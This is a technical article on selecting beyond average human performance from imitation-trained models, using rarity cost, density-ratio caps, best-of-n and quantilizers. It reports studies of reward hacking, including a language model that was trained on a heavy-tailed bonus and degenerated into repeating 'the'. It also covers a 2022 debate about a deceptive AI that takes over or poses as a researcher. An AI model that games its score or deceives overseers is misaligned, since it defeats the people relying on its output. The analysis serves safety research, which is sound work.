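# How rare superhuman performance is within human behavior, and what selecting for it does to safety guarantees

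## What does it mean to exceed human performance by selecting among human behavior?

Imitation learning trains an AI model to reproduce what people do, using data such as essays, chess games, computer programs or recordings of someone steering a robot arm. By default, the model performs about as well as the people it learned from. To get better performance, one can either keep only its best outputs or ask it for the kind of output that goes with an excellent result. Both are forms of selection, meaning that they discard most of the pool of behavior and add nothing to it.

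Imitation provides some assurance of safety, because if the people who supplied the data almost never do anything disastrous, a faithful copy of them almost never will either. Selection weakens that assurance, and we can calculate an upper bound on how much.

The calculation starts from the *human distribution* P, which is the probability distribution over behaviors that the human demonstrators would produce in a given situation. A behavior can be as small as a chess move or as large as a finished proof. P depends heavily on the situation, since schoolchildren and professional historians write very different essays on the French Revolution. An *imitator* is a learned model that approximates P and can be sampled from. The arithmetic is simplest for an imitator that copies P exactly, although no real one does. The *score* is the number somebody uses to rank the outputs, such as a grade or the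 points in a game. It may differ from what that person really wants, since an essay can earn a high grade by flattering the examiner.

### Three ways to select

*Conditioning* means keeping only samples that meet some condition, such as a grade of at least 95. The *selection probability*, p, is the chance that an unselected sample meets the condition. A crude way to condition is to draw samples until one passes. A model can also learn to treat the condition as an instruction. *Safety considerations for online generative modeling* (Marks, 2022) describes this for a decision transformer, a network that treats a game as a sequence of states, rewards and actions and learns to predict the next item. After training on records of people playing the Atari game Breakout, the network will play like a typical person. If it is asked to continue a record that begins with a high score, it will try to play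 like a person who gets a high score.

*Best-of-n* means drawing n samples and keeping the one with the highest score. It is a popular way to improve language models without retraining them. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues note in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024) that it often does better than more elaborate methods that drift equally far from the original model.

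Jessica Taylor proposed *quantilizing* in 2015 as a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. Taylor's paper, *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization*, appeared at an AAAI conference workshop in 2016. A *quantilizer* samples at random from the top fraction q, ranked by score, of a trusted distribution, which might well be human behavior. The proposal was a response to concerns about systems that maximize a score. MIRI's announcement, *New paper*, gives the example of a machine built to make money on the stock market regardless of whether this causes a crash.

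Lowering q from 1 towards zero moves a quantilizer from imitating the demonstrators to picking the highest-scoring action that any of them would ever take (Carey, 2019, *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*). Ties aside, quantilizing is conditioning with a threshold set by rank, and its selection probability p equals q.

### What rarity costs

The usual measure of how far selection has moved a distribution is the *KL divergence*. It is the average, over samples from the new distribution, of the log ratio of each sample's probability under the new distribution to its probability under the original. When we select by conditioning on an event A of probability p, we call the resulting distribution Q.

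Q(x) = P(x)/p if x is in A, and 0 otherwise.

KL(Q‖P) = average under Q of log[Q(x)/P(x)] = log(1/p).

Every surviving behavior becomes exactly 1/p times more likely, so the ratio inside the logarithm is the same for all of them and the average is log(1/p), the *rarity cost*. Its unit is the nat for natural logarithms and the bit for base 2, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. Rarity costs add along a chain of selections. Taking the top tenth and then the top tenth of that tenth adds 2.3 nats each time, for a total of 4.6 nats, the same as taking the top hundredth at once.

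Best-of-n has a slightly lower price. For scores that vary continuously, it costs

log n − (n−1)/n nats,

which for large n is about one nat less than log n. To see where the formula comes from, give each behavior its percentile rank u, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Drawing n samples and keeping the best multiplies the probability of a behavior at rank u by n·uⁿ⁻¹. That factor is n at the very top and close to zero for anything mediocre. The cost is the average logarithm of the factor over the outputs that best-of-n actually returns. For those outputs log u averages −1/n, and the formula follows.

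Beirami and colleagues proved that this expression is only an upper bound, although researchers had for years treated it as always exact. In their counterexample, a model has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. As n grows, best-of-n almost always returns the better one, but the divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, showed that the formula is exact when scores are continuous and no two outputs have the same score. Ordinary text comes close to that case. According to Beirami and colleagues, the error is at most 2n(n−1) times the probability of the model's most likely output, so the formula is fine for essays, where the same text hardly ever turns up twice, but it can be badly off for multiple-choice answers.

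### What carries over from the demonstrators

Let B be the set of catastrophic behaviors, and call P(B), the probability that an unselected sample from the human distribution is catastrophic, the *catastrophe base rate*. After conditioning on A, the probability of catastrophe is

Q(B) = P(A and B)/p ≤ P(B)/p.

The *density-ratio cap* is the largest factor by which selection can multiply the probability of any behavior. For conditioning, the cap is 1/p, so selection makes any bad behavior at most 1/p times as likely. This is the simplest form of the inherited guarantee. Carey states the same bound for a quantilizer as 1/q. For best-of-n, the cap is n, because a catastrophic winner requires at least one catastrophic sample among the n, and the chance of that is at most n·P(B).

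Taylor stated the result as a bound on expected cost, which also covers harms that vary in severity. According to MIRI's summary, a quantilizer's expected cost is at most ten times that of the distribution it draws from if it picks from the top 10% of actions, and at most a hundred times if it picks from the top 1%.

Suppose an imitator of student essays includes a damaging falsehood about a real person in one essay in 100,000, and a school selects only the best 1 in 100. That selection has a rarity of 4.6 nats, or 6.6 bits, and can multiply the rate of such falsehoods by at most 100, so at most one selected essay in 1,000 will contain one. The rate may be far lower. If grades are unrelated to defamation, it stays at one in 100,000, and if graders mark defamation down, it falls further. The rate reaches the bound only if every defamatory essay is in the top 1%, perhaps because scandalous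 claims make for lively reading.

Now suppose the school draws 100 essays and keeps the best. Again, no essay can become more than 100 times likelier to be chosen, but the result is slightly worse. The winner's average rank is about the 99.0th percentile, against 99.5 for a random pick from the top 1%, and in roughly 37% of cases none of the 100 essays is in the top 1%. Taylor proved that no strategy under the same cap has a higher expected score than the quantilizer. This is because the best policy under a cap of 100 is to make the highest-scoring behavior 100 times likelier, then the next, and so on until the probabilities add up to one, which happens at exactly the top 1%.

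Some forms of selection have no such cap. Marks discusses a variant that weights each action in proportion to the exponential of its reward, so a high enough reward makes an action probable even if it was very rare among the demonstrations. Marks was more nervous about this variant than about asking for a fixed score or percentile. The arithmetic supports that preference, because if rewards have no upper limit, neither does the factor that multiplies an action's original probability.

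Even a firm cap limits only the multiplication, not the harm already in the distribution. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) makes a similar distinction for language models whose outputs must first pass a learned safety filter. Conditioning on the filter divides the surviving probabilities by the chance of passing, as above. The paper separates *contamination*, the unsafe outputs that the filter lets through, from *amplification*, the extra weight that later selection for reward puts on them. Staying close to the filtered distribution limits amplification but does not reduce contamination.

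Once p is as small as P(B), the bound reaches 1 and rules nothing out. A bound in that state is a *vacuous guarantee*.

### The debate of 2022

Taylor's trusted distribution was theoretical because nobody could write down the probabilities of human actions. Large language models changed that, at least for text. In 2022, users of LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two websites where AI safety researchers post informal work, began debating what one could safely get from such a model by conditioning it.

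Jermyn (2022), in *Conditioning Generative Models*, imagined a model that predicts text perfectly under any condition, and a prompt that introduces its author as Alice, the world's best alignment researcher. The prompt could include evidence of Alice's ability, such as proofs of 132 known theorems, but problems that humans have already solved cannot specify someone much better than the best humans. Jermyn therefore described a world in which Alice has solved 47 open problems and both machines and respected researchers have checked the solutions. A commenter objected that if a future is very unlikely given the present world, much of its probability may come from dangerous histories, such as one where a deceptive AI took over some years earlier and arranged the evidence. The commenter preferred to ask only for worlds that are reasonably likely given the present one.

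More optimistically, *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* (2022) argued that conditioning ranks outcomes by how likely they are, not by how well they achieve a goal. Asked for a lot of paperclips, a predictive model describes somebody buying them at a store, whereas a maximizer might do something far stranger. The argument seems right as far as it goes, and it is compatible with the commenter's fear. Ranking by likelihood protects the user as long as some ordinary route to the requested result is more probable than all the strange routes combined. There are plenty of ordinary ways to get paperclips, but very few for a single author to have solved forty-seven open problems.

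Jermyn (2022), in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, observed that sampling from a suitably conditioned model is a natural way to build a quantilizer, and concluded that the quantilizer is more dangerous than the underlying model to the extent that it is more powerful. One commenter replied that this misses the point of quantilizers, which are meant to be safer than maximizers, not safer than imitators. The commenter also expected the statistical trade-off to matter less than the possibility that the training distribution was never safe. That concern is fair, because the cap is a multiple of P(B), and the multiplier is of little use to someone who does not know P(B).

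The debate contributed to *Conditioning Predictive Models*, a long treatment by Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023). They found several potentially fatal problems with the approach but still judged careful conditioning to be the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman abilities out of language models.

### How far above human?

"Slightly superhuman" can mean several things, some far rarer than others. Jermyn's post on quantilizers describes some of them. A single sample gives the work of a random good person, and a better prompt gives the work of an extremely capable one, such as a leading biologist. Heavier selection gives the work of that biologist having the best insight of a lifetime, of biologists so capable that they are unlikely to exist, or of a deceptive AI posing as a brilliant biologist, which was the case that worried Jermyn most.

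The least demanding way to exceed human performance is to do better than the average demonstrator. Picking from the better half of human behavior takes 0.69 nats of selection and at most doubles the risk. Many useful products need no more than this, especially as a machine can also work faster than the people it copies. But speed alone does not change the quality of the work, and in *When to use quantilization*, Carey (2019) says the main drawback of pure imitation is that it basically yields only superintelligence of speed.

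The next level is *above the best living person*. About 8 billion people are alive, so the probability of drawing the best of them at random is one in 8 billion, a rarity of about 22.8 nats, or 33 bits.

| Selection probability p | Rarity cost log(1/p), nats | The same in bits | Density-ratio cap | Cost of best-of-n with n = 1/p, nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.69 | 1.0 | 2 | 0.19 |
| 1 in 100 | 4.6 | 6.6 | 100 | 3.6 |
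| 1 in 1 million | 13.8 | 19.9 | 1 million | 12.8 |
| 1 in 8 billion | 22.8 | 32.9 | 8 billion | 21.8 |

Every further bit of selection doubles the number of samples that brute-force selection needs, so thirty-three bits is more than it sounds. This doubling is why Jermyn doubted that quantilizers could compete with simply training a bigger model. Every further bit also doubles the cap on harm, even for a model that takes conditions as instructions and so doesn't need the extra samples.

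The yardstick measures how rare a person is, not how rare a single attempt is. If we draw the best living mathematician and look at one attempt at a proof, we get that person's work on an ordinary day, which may well fail. Selecting the kind of attempt that succeeds for this person once in a thousand tries takes another 6.9 nats, or 29.7 in all. The yardstick can also be too high, because lesser mathematicians have brilliant days and there are very many of them, so a single proof at the best mathematician's usual level may be much more common than one in 8 billion. Demonstrators also aren't usually a fair sample of humanity. If P already describes a million professional mathematicians, selecting the best of them takes only 13.8 nats. *Strongly superhuman* will mean reliably above the level that the best living person reaches in their best attempts.

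The last sense is *beyond anything people could do*. The probability of such results under P is zero, or too small to estimate, so their rarity is infinite or unknown. Exact selection from human behavior cannot reach them. Marks therefore expected models that imitate people to work at the upper end of human ability and not much beyond it. A learned imitator will still produce something when asked for such a result, but the human distribution gives no assurance about what it will produce.

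### Light and heavy tails

How much the score improves with each additional nat of rarity depends on how quickly high scores become less likely. A distribution has a *light tail* if the probability of extreme scores falls at least exponentially fast, and a *heavy tail* if it falls more slowly than any exponential.

When a high performance threshold rises in steps of ten points, the share of remaining people that each step removes depends on the tail of the score distribution. With an exponential tail, each step removes the same share, say nine in ten. With a bell curve, whose tail is lighter, the share grows until a single step removes almost everyone left. With a typical heavy tail, the share shrinks, so people who have passed a higher threshold have a better chance of passing the next one. Height behaves like the bell curve, so someone taller than two meters is probably only just taller.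 Book sales are closer to the heavy-tailed case, so a novel that has sold more than a million copies may well have sold two million.

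## How fast does performance improve with selection when the tail is light?

If we keep the best fraction e^(−L) of what the demonstrators would produce, the rarity cost is L nats, and the lowest surviving score is the number t for which

P(score > t) = e^(−L).

This rule works for any continuous score and depends only on the tail. Suppose one student essay in a thousand scores above 90. Then 6.9 nats of selection yield essays that all score above 90, whether the average score is 40 or 70.

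Each further nat of selection raises the threshold by roughly one divided by the hazard rate, which is the rate at which the remaining samples drop out as the threshold rises. If about a tenth of them drop out per point, one more nat raises the threshold by about ten points. The hazard rate is constant for an exponential tail but rises along a Gaussian tail, where each nat adds less than the one before. Near a finite maximum, the rate grows without limit and further nats add almost nothing.

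The gain in points from selection depends on the scale used for scoring. Replacing every score with its logarithm changes that gain but not how rare a sample is, because rarity depends only on rank. It can also change whether the tail is light. For example, if the logarithm of a score follows a bell curve, the score has a heavy tail. Before calling a tail light, one should therefore choose a scale on which a point is worth about the same at every level.

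### The square-root ceiling

The rule above gives the lowest score that survives a cut. For many light tails, the maximum rise in the *average* score grows with the square root of the KL divergence, however someone produces the new distribution.

A score is *sub-Gaussian* with scale σ if, for every number λ,

log E_P[exp(λ(score − mean))] ≤ λ²σ²/2,

where E_P is the average under the original distribution. A bell curve with standard deviation σ satisfies this with equality, and the condition roughly means that the tails are no fatter than that curve's.

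Mroueh derives the ceiling from a formula by Donsker and Varadhan, which holds for any new distribution Q and any function f of the behavior for which the averages exist:

KL(Q‖P) ≥ E_Q[f] − log E_P[exp(f)].

To prove this, we multiply every probability under P by exp(f) and rescale so that the total is one, which gives a third distribution. The left side of the formula exceeds the right side by exactly the KL divergence of Q from that third distribution, and a KL divergence is never negative.

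Now let f be λ(score − mean), with λ positive. The first average is then λ times the gain in mean score, and the sub-Gaussian condition limits the second term. Dividing by λ gives

gain ≤ KL/λ + λσ²/2.

This is true for every positive λ, so we may pick the one that makes the right side smallest. That is λ = √(2·KL)/σ, where the two terms are equal, and the result is

gain ≤ σ√(2·KL).

Two nats can raise the mean by at most 2σ, eight nats by 4σ, and eighteen nats by 6σ.

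The proof holds whether Q came from conditioning, best-of-n or retraining a network. Mroueh therefore concludes that no algorithm can exceed the ceiling, and that the only way to raise it is to start from a distribution with a fatter tail. An imitator would need other demonstrators. Demonstrators with a higher average give it a better starting point, but it gains more from the same number of nats only if their performance varies more at the top.

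The fatter tail that Mroueh considers first is the *sub-gamma* tail, which lies between a bell curve and an exponential. In its definition, λ²σ²/2 becomes λ²σ²/(2(1−cλ)), for λ between zero and 1/c, and the ceiling acquires a linear term:

gain ≤ σ√(2·KL) + c·KL.

The linear term is larger than the square-root term when the divergence exceeds 2σ²/c². This threshold is 200 nats if c is a tenth of σ, but only 18 nats if c is a third of σ, which is less than the rarity of the best living person (22.8 nats). A departure from the bell curve that is barely visible in a few hundred samples could therefore matter a good deal among the very best.

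Any score with a finite range is also sub-Gaussian, with σ at most half the range R. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, state the resulting limit on improvement as R√(KL/2). This limit is of little use for strong selection because it already equals the whole range when KL is two nats.

### Reaching the ceiling, and what it costs in safety

A bell curve reaches the ceiling exactly. If scores are measured in standard deviations from the mean and Q is the same curve shifted m to the right, the log ratio of Q's density to the original density at score x is mx − m²/2. The average of x under Q is m, so the average log ratio, which is Q's divergence from the original curve, is m² − m²/2 = m²/2. The ceiling on the gain is therefore √(2·m²/2) = m, which equals the actual gain. Zhu and Van Roy (2026) prove in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for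 Open-Ended Learning* that no other distribution with mean m has as small a divergence from the original curve. The divergence of any alternative is m²/2 plus its own divergence from Q.

To produce the shift, we multiply the probability of each behavior by a factor proportional to exp(m·score). This is the exponential weighting that made Marks nervous, and it has no density-ratio cap. Take the school from the previous section, with a limit of 4.6 nats, and assume that grades follow a bell curve. Keeping the top 1% of essays gives a mean 2.67 standard deviations above average, while exponential weighting gives 3.03. But suppose one essay in 100,000 is defamatory, and these essays score the highest. Then about one essay in nine is defamatory under exponential weighting, compared with one in 1,000 when the school keeps the top 1%.

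A limit on KL divergence alone permits even worse outcomes. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) shows that raising an action of small base probability δ to probability q requires a KL divergence of about q·log(1/δ) nats. Under a fixed limit, the probability one can give to the action therefore falls only as 1/log(1/δ). For the school's 4.6 nats and an event of one in 100,000, the exact formula allows a probability of 46%. Giving up a third of a standard deviation seems a small sacrifice for the cap that conditioning provides.

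Most scores don't follow a bell curve exactly, and for them the ceiling is usually out of reach. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, work out the best gain exactly. They consider a developer who maximizes the average score minus a penalty λ for each nat of divergence. The solution multiplies each probability by exp(score/λ) and rescales, and the gain is

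λ·[KL(Q‖P) + KL(P‖Q)].

The sum in brackets is the Jeffreys divergence. The result follows because log(Q/P) equals score/λ minus a constant. Averaging both sides under Q and subtracting their averages under P turns the left side into the Jeffreys divergence and the right side into the gain divided by λ.

For a bell curve, each of the two divergences is m²/2 and the penalty is 1/m, so the gain is m, exactly the maximum the square-root law allows. Monteiro Paes and colleagues therefore go too far when they present their result as disproving the law, which they call a bound that nobody can achieve. The exact formula is still the better tool for other shapes, since one can estimate it from unselected samples before training anything. In their tests, this usually took fewer than a thousand samples per query.

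Such estimates get worse as selection gets stronger. Even 10,000 samples seldom include anything much rarer than one in 10,000, or 9.2 nats, so going further requires assuming a shape for the tail. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) assumes a Gaussian tail. Its histograms show 5,000 scores for each of two partial answers that a small language model gave to a competition mathematics problem. The bulk of the scores was skewed, but the top end looked Gaussian. This is reasonable evidence about the first eight nats or so for a machine's answers graded by a machine, but it is weak evidence about the twentieth nat and no evidence about people.

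### What each standard deviation costs

The table shows how many nats of selection are needed for every selected sample to lie at least a given number of standard deviations above the mean of a bell curve. The last two columns compare the mean score of the selected samples with the square-root ceiling for the same number of nats.

| Threshold, standard deviations | Selection probability p | Rarity cost, nats | Mean of the selected samples | Ceiling on the mean |
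|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.023 | 3.8 | 2.37 | 2.75 |
| 3 | 0.00135 | 6.6 | 3.28 | 3.64 |
| 5 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 15.1 | 5.19 | 5.49 |
| 6 | 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 20.7 | 6.16 | 6.44 |
| 7 | 1.3 × 10⁻¹² | 27.4 | 7.14 | 7.40 |
| 10 | 7.6 × 10⁻²⁴ | 53.2 | 10.10 | 10.32 |

Simple conditioning comes close to the ceiling but never reaches it. For the larger thresholds z, log(1/p) is close to z²/2 + log(z√(2π)), where p is the probability of exceeding z. The first term dominates, so the gain grows roughly as √(2·log(1/p)).

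The same relation means that rarity grows exponentially in the square of the gain. Raising the threshold from two standard deviations to three makes the selected behavior 17 times rarer, while going from six to seven makes it 770 times rarer. Doubling the threshold from five to ten changes the rarity from one sample in 3.5 million to one in about 10²³. The density-ratio cap grows by the same factors, so the inherited guarantee also weakens exponentially in the square of the gain.

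On this scale, the best of 8 billion people would stand about 6.3 standard deviations above the mean. Selecting someone at seven standard deviations would require only 4.6 more nats, equivalent to finding the best person in a population a hundred times as large. Selecting someone twice as far from the mean as the best living person would take about 84 nats in total. If ability followed a bell curve, moderately more selection could therefore go slightly beyond the best living person, but going far beyond would take an absurd amount.

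### Best-of-n on a light tail

Best-of-n follows the same curve with some delay. A classic result in extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, is that the distribution of the largest of n independent draws, suitably rescaled, approaches one of three families as n grows, if it converges at all. Bell curves and exponentials lead to the Gumbel family, scores with a finite maximum typically lead to the Weibull family, and heavy tails such as the Pareto distribution lead to the Fréchet family. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) applies this result to language models.

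For a bell curve, the usual estimate of the best score is √(2·log n) standard deviations above the mean. With a thousand samples that is 3.7, which is too optimistic. Yano and colleagues include the standard correction, which subtracts

(log log n + log 4π) / (2√(2·log n))

and brings the figure down to 3.1. The true average is 3.24. Even at a million samples the correction is about half a standard deviation. Yano and colleagues describe the approach to the Gumbel family as slow, whereas *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) reports a good match from n = 32 onward, after 10,000 simulated trials at each size. These may not conflict, because a histogram of trials mostly shows the middle of the distribution, and the slow part may be further out.

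Best-of-n with a thousand samples has a KL divergence of 5.9 nats. The ceiling on the gain at that divergence is 3.44, and best-of-n achieves 94% of it. Monteiro Paes and colleagues also found best-of-n close to their exact limit in experiments on summarization and safety. Best-of-n can do much worse when there are only a few possible outputs. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives an example with three outputs of probability 0.75, 0.2 and 0.05, where the rarest has by far the highest score and best-of-n stays well below the limit until n is around 50. The paper's remedy is to choose among the n samples at random, with weights proportional to exp(score/λ). The divergence between the resulting distribution and the optimal one for that λ shrinks as 1/n.

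So far the score has been taken at face value. Yano and colleagues ask what happens if correct and incorrect answers have different score distributions, both Gaussian. At small n, the group with the higher mean tends to win. At large n, the group with the larger spread wins, whatever the means. The best scores of the two groups draw level at roughly

n = exp[(difference in means)² / (2·(difference in standard deviations)²)].

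If correct answers score one point higher on average, but have a standard deviation of 1 compared with 1.25 for incorrect ones, then increasing the number of samples beyond e⁸, or about 3,000, makes the highest-scoring answer less likely to be correct. The same arithmetic would apply to careful and reckless ways of doing a job if the reckless ones vary more in score.

A second ceiling comes from how much the judge knows. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model a large stock of responses with independent Gaussian true scores. Annotators compare M pairs and report which response in each pair is better. A user's request then makes a random fraction a of the stock eligible. Whoever selects on this information gains at most

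σ√(2·min{KL, log(1 + 2aM)}).

The first term in the minimum is the same ceiling as before. The second arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses and give no evidence that any other response is better than average. Even with every response eligible, 300,000 comparisons can produce a gain of at most 5.2 standard deviations, and a gain of ten would require more than 10²¹.

That last number depends on scores being independent, meaning that judging one essay gives no information about another. Real graders generalize, so they might need far fewer comparisons. The broad pattern did appear in experiments by Aouad and colleagues, where the best achievable gain grew about as the square root of log M, although log M fit nearly as well.

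### Exponential tails

If the probability of exceeding t is exp(−t/b), L nats of selection put the threshold at bL. Each additional nat raises it by b, and each tenfold increase in rarity raises it by about 2.3b, no matter how far selection has gone. The survivors average b above the threshold, just as the full population averages b above zero, so their mean also rises by b per nat. With best-of-n, each doubling of n adds about 0.69b to the expected maximum when n is large.

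Selection that uses 20.7 nats raises the mean of a bell curve by 6.2 standard deviations, but it raises the mean of an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation is b, by 20.7 standard deviations. In the exponential case, reaching twice the threshold for the best living person takes exactly twice as many nats, about 46 in all. Rarity still grows exponentially with the gain, rather than with the square of the gain as it does for a bell curve.

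Linear growth can also come from bell curves if there are enough of them to choose from. Zhu and Van Roy study a decision problem with infinitely many switches. Each switch has a hidden value drawn from a bell curve with mean −1 and standard deviation 1, and the reward is the sum of the values of the switches that are on. They define the *bit-equivalent* of a reward as the least information about the hidden values needed to achieve it on average. This is closely related to the rarity cost, since it is the average KL divergence between the choices of an informed agent and those of an agent that makes each choice just as often overall but knows nothing about the hidden values.

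In this problem, every unit of reward requires at least two nats. Suppose the agent knows enough to pick switches whose values follow the same bell curve as blind picks, but shifted up by d. This takes d²/2 nats per switch and earns d − 1, because a blind pick loses 1. Each unit of reward therefore requires d²/(2(d−1)) nats, which reaches its minimum of 2 at d = 2. Getting a large reward from one switch would take roughly half its square in nats, so the agent needs far fewer nats if it takes a modest gain from each of many switches. It can do this only because the values are independent and add up.

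By contrast, Zhu and Van Roy show that trying T options with independent, identically distributed values gives a bit-equivalent of at most log T. This is the same situation as best-of-n, where multiplying the number of attempts only adds to the number of nats.

### Scores with a finite maximum

Many scores cannot exceed some maximum, such as full marks. What matters then is how quickly selection closes the remaining gap. In the standard model of such a tail, the probability of coming within a distance g of the maximum is (g/G)^k, where G is the gap at which we start. Solving for g gives

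g = G·p^(1/k).

Extreme value theorists write this with a shape parameter of −1/k. For a shape of −0.2, k is 5, and selecting one sample in 100,000 leaves (10⁻⁵)^0.2 = 0.1 of the original gap. Selecting by another factor of 100,000 leaves a hundredth. Each nat of selection removes about 18% of the remaining gap, so gains in points become tiny while the density-ratio cap keeps growing at the usual rate. The gap closes more slowly when the shape is closer to zero. At −0.05, selecting one sample in 100,000 leaves 56% of the gap.

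Zhu and Van Roy find a similar limit when they squeeze their total reward into the range from 0 to 1 with an S-shaped (logistic) function. To reach an average reward of ρ, an agent needs at least

2·log(1/(1−ρ)) − 2·log 2 nats.

An average of 0.99 requires at least 7.8 nats and 0.999 at least 12.4, so each further nine adds 4.6 to the minimum.

If people sometimes reach the maximum score, however, a finite divergence is enough to reach it every time. When one program in a thousand passes all its tests, conditioning on a full pass takes 6.9 nats of divergence, and no further selection can improve the test score. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves more generally that the least divergence needed for a given average score rises ever more steeply as the average increases, but never exceeds log(1/a), where a is the probability of a perfect score. For the programs, a pass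 rate of 50% requires 2.8 nats, 90% requires 5.9, and 100% requires 6.9.

Nobody can be strongly superhuman on a test where the best people already get full marks in their best attempts. An imitator can only get full marks more reliably. Measuring anything beyond that requires harder questions, on which the same demonstrators are less likely to get a perfect score.

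## What changes when the tail is heavy?

Each extra nat of selection adds at most a roughly constant number of points when the tail is light, but adds more points the further selection has already gone when the tail is heavy. The two standard models of a heavy tail are the log-normal and Pareto distributions.

A score is *log-normal* if its logarithm follows a bell curve, as tends to happen when many independent factors multiply together. If the logarithm has standard deviation σ, someone z standard deviations up that bell curve scores e^(σz) times the median. At a rarity cost of L nats, z is roughly √(2L), so

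level ≈ median · e^(σ√(2L)).

The approximation z ≈ √(2L) is too high when L is modest. At L = 6.9 nats, it gives 3.7, but the true z is 3.1. For σ = 1, this means an estimate of 41 times the median when the true value is 22 times.

A *Pareto* score has a minimum m and an index a, and exceeds t with probability (m/t)^a. Setting this equal to e^(−L) gives

level = m · e^(L/a).

A smaller index a means a heavier tail. With a = 2, keeping the best 1 in 1,000 (about 6.9 nats of selection) multiplies the lowest surviving score by √1000, or about 32. Keeping the best 1 in 1,000 of the survivors multiplies it by 32 again. On a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, the first selection puts the lowest surviving score at 146, and the second raises it only to 171.

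The table gives the lowest surviving score as a multiple of the median.

| Selection probability p | Rarity cost, nats | Bell curve (standard deviation 15% of the median) | Exponential | Log-normal (σ = 1) | Pareto (a = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4.6 | 1.35 | 6.6 | 10 | 7.1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.9 | 1.46 | 10 | 22 | 22 |
| 1 in 1 million | 13.8 | 1.71 | 20 | 116 | 707 |
| 1 in 8 billion | 22.8 | 1.95 | 33 | 560 | 63,000 |

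The log-normal and the Pareto agree at 1 in 1,000 but differ by a factor of more than 100 at 1 in 8 billion, so a distribution that fits well at one level of selection can be far off at the next.

For safety, the key quantity is the extra selection needed to go well beyond the best living person. Doubling that person's score takes 1.4 more nats under this Pareto distribution, which multiplies the density-ratio cap by four. Under the log-normal, it takes 4.7 more nats and multiplies the cap by about 110. Under a bell curve, getting twice as far from the mean as the best living person takes about 60 more nats. If human results have a Pareto tail and the score measures what we want, strongly superhuman results need not weaken the inherited guarantee much more than matching the best human already does.

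### Raising the mean but not the typical result

No method can raise the average of a score with a sub-Gaussian tail by more than σ√(2·KL). There is no such limit when the tail is heavy, as *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves in Theorem 1. For any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean, there is another distribution whose mean is as high as we like and whose KL divergence from the original is as small as we like.

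Their construction picks a very high score t and raises the probability of exceeding it to c/t, leaving everything else in proportion. Each of these jackpots is worth more than t, so together they add at least about c to the mean. The divergence is at most about

(c/t) · log(1/P(score > t)).

Under a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the cost approaches zero as t increases, while the gain stays at c or more. With an exponential tail, the logarithm is proportional to t, so the cost does not approach zero.

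The Pareto distribution with a = 2 and a minimum of 1 has a mean of 2 and a median of 1.41, and one sample in a trillion exceeds a million. If that probability rises to one in 100,000, the samples above a million, which average two million, add 20 to the mean and bring it to 22. The median stays at 1.41, and someone who draws a hundred samples will almost certainly see none above a million.

The KL divergence of this change is only 0.00015 nats because KL is an *average* log ratio. Each jackpot has become ten million times more likely, a log ratio of 16.1 nats, but only one sample in 100,000 is a jackpot.

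A density-ratio cap prevents this because it applies to the jackpots too. Under a cap of K, the mean of a non-negative score can grow at most K-fold. For this Pareto distribution, the highest mean possible is exactly 2√K, which we reach by keeping the top 1/K. A mean of 22 then requires a cap of 121, or 4.8 nats, about 30,000 times as many as the jackpot method used. But the typical result also improves, with the worst survivor scoring 11 and the median at 15.6.

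Theorem 2 shows that when the tail is light, limiting the KL divergence also limits the mean, and the largest possible gain shrinks to zero as the divergence does. With a bell curve, a divergence of 0.00015 nats can raise the mean by at most 0.017 standard deviations. This bound comes from the Donsker–Varadhan formula, which uses the average of exp(λ·score) for a positive λ. Under a heavy tail, that average is infinite for every positive λ, so the formula gives no bound.

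Between KL and the cap lies a family of measures, the *Rényi divergences*. The one of order α is

(1/(α−1)) · log E_Q[(Q/P)^(α−1)],

which approaches KL as α falls to 1 and the logarithm of the density-ratio cap as α grows. The higher the order, the more a few very large ratios count. For the jackpots above, order 2 already gives 4.6 nats.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, study tails that fall like exp(−t^θ). For θ below 1, these are heavy, though lighter than a log-normal. They prove that under a budget of D nats at any order above 1, the gain grows at most like D^(1/θ). Best-of-n respects such a budget, and its expected score grows like (log n)^(1/θ). At θ = 1/2, doubling the nats therefore roughly quadruples the score. For Pareto tails, a budget at order α is guaranteed to limit the mean only if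 the score raised to the power α/(α−1) has a finite average. When a = 2, this requires an order above 2.

Zhang and colleagues also give a simple example. A judge looks at n samples, picks the best one with probability c/log n, and otherwise picks at random. As n grows, the KL divergence of the chosen sample's distribution from the original stays bounded, but at θ = 1/2 the average score of the chosen sample grows without limit.

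Kwa and colleagues extend Theorem 1 to language models (Theorem 3). A model writes by appending one token at a time, so any distribution over finished texts can be produced by some way of choosing tokens. The theorem shows only that bad models exist close to the original one, and training may not find them. To test whether it could, Kwa and colleagues trained a billion-parameter language model on an ordinary reward plus an artificial, heavy-tailed bonus for the word "the". They adjusted the penalty to target a KL divergence of 0.5. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text with a few too many instances of "the". Later it wrote little besides "the", and its reward passed a billion. They point out that clipping the reward would have prevented this.

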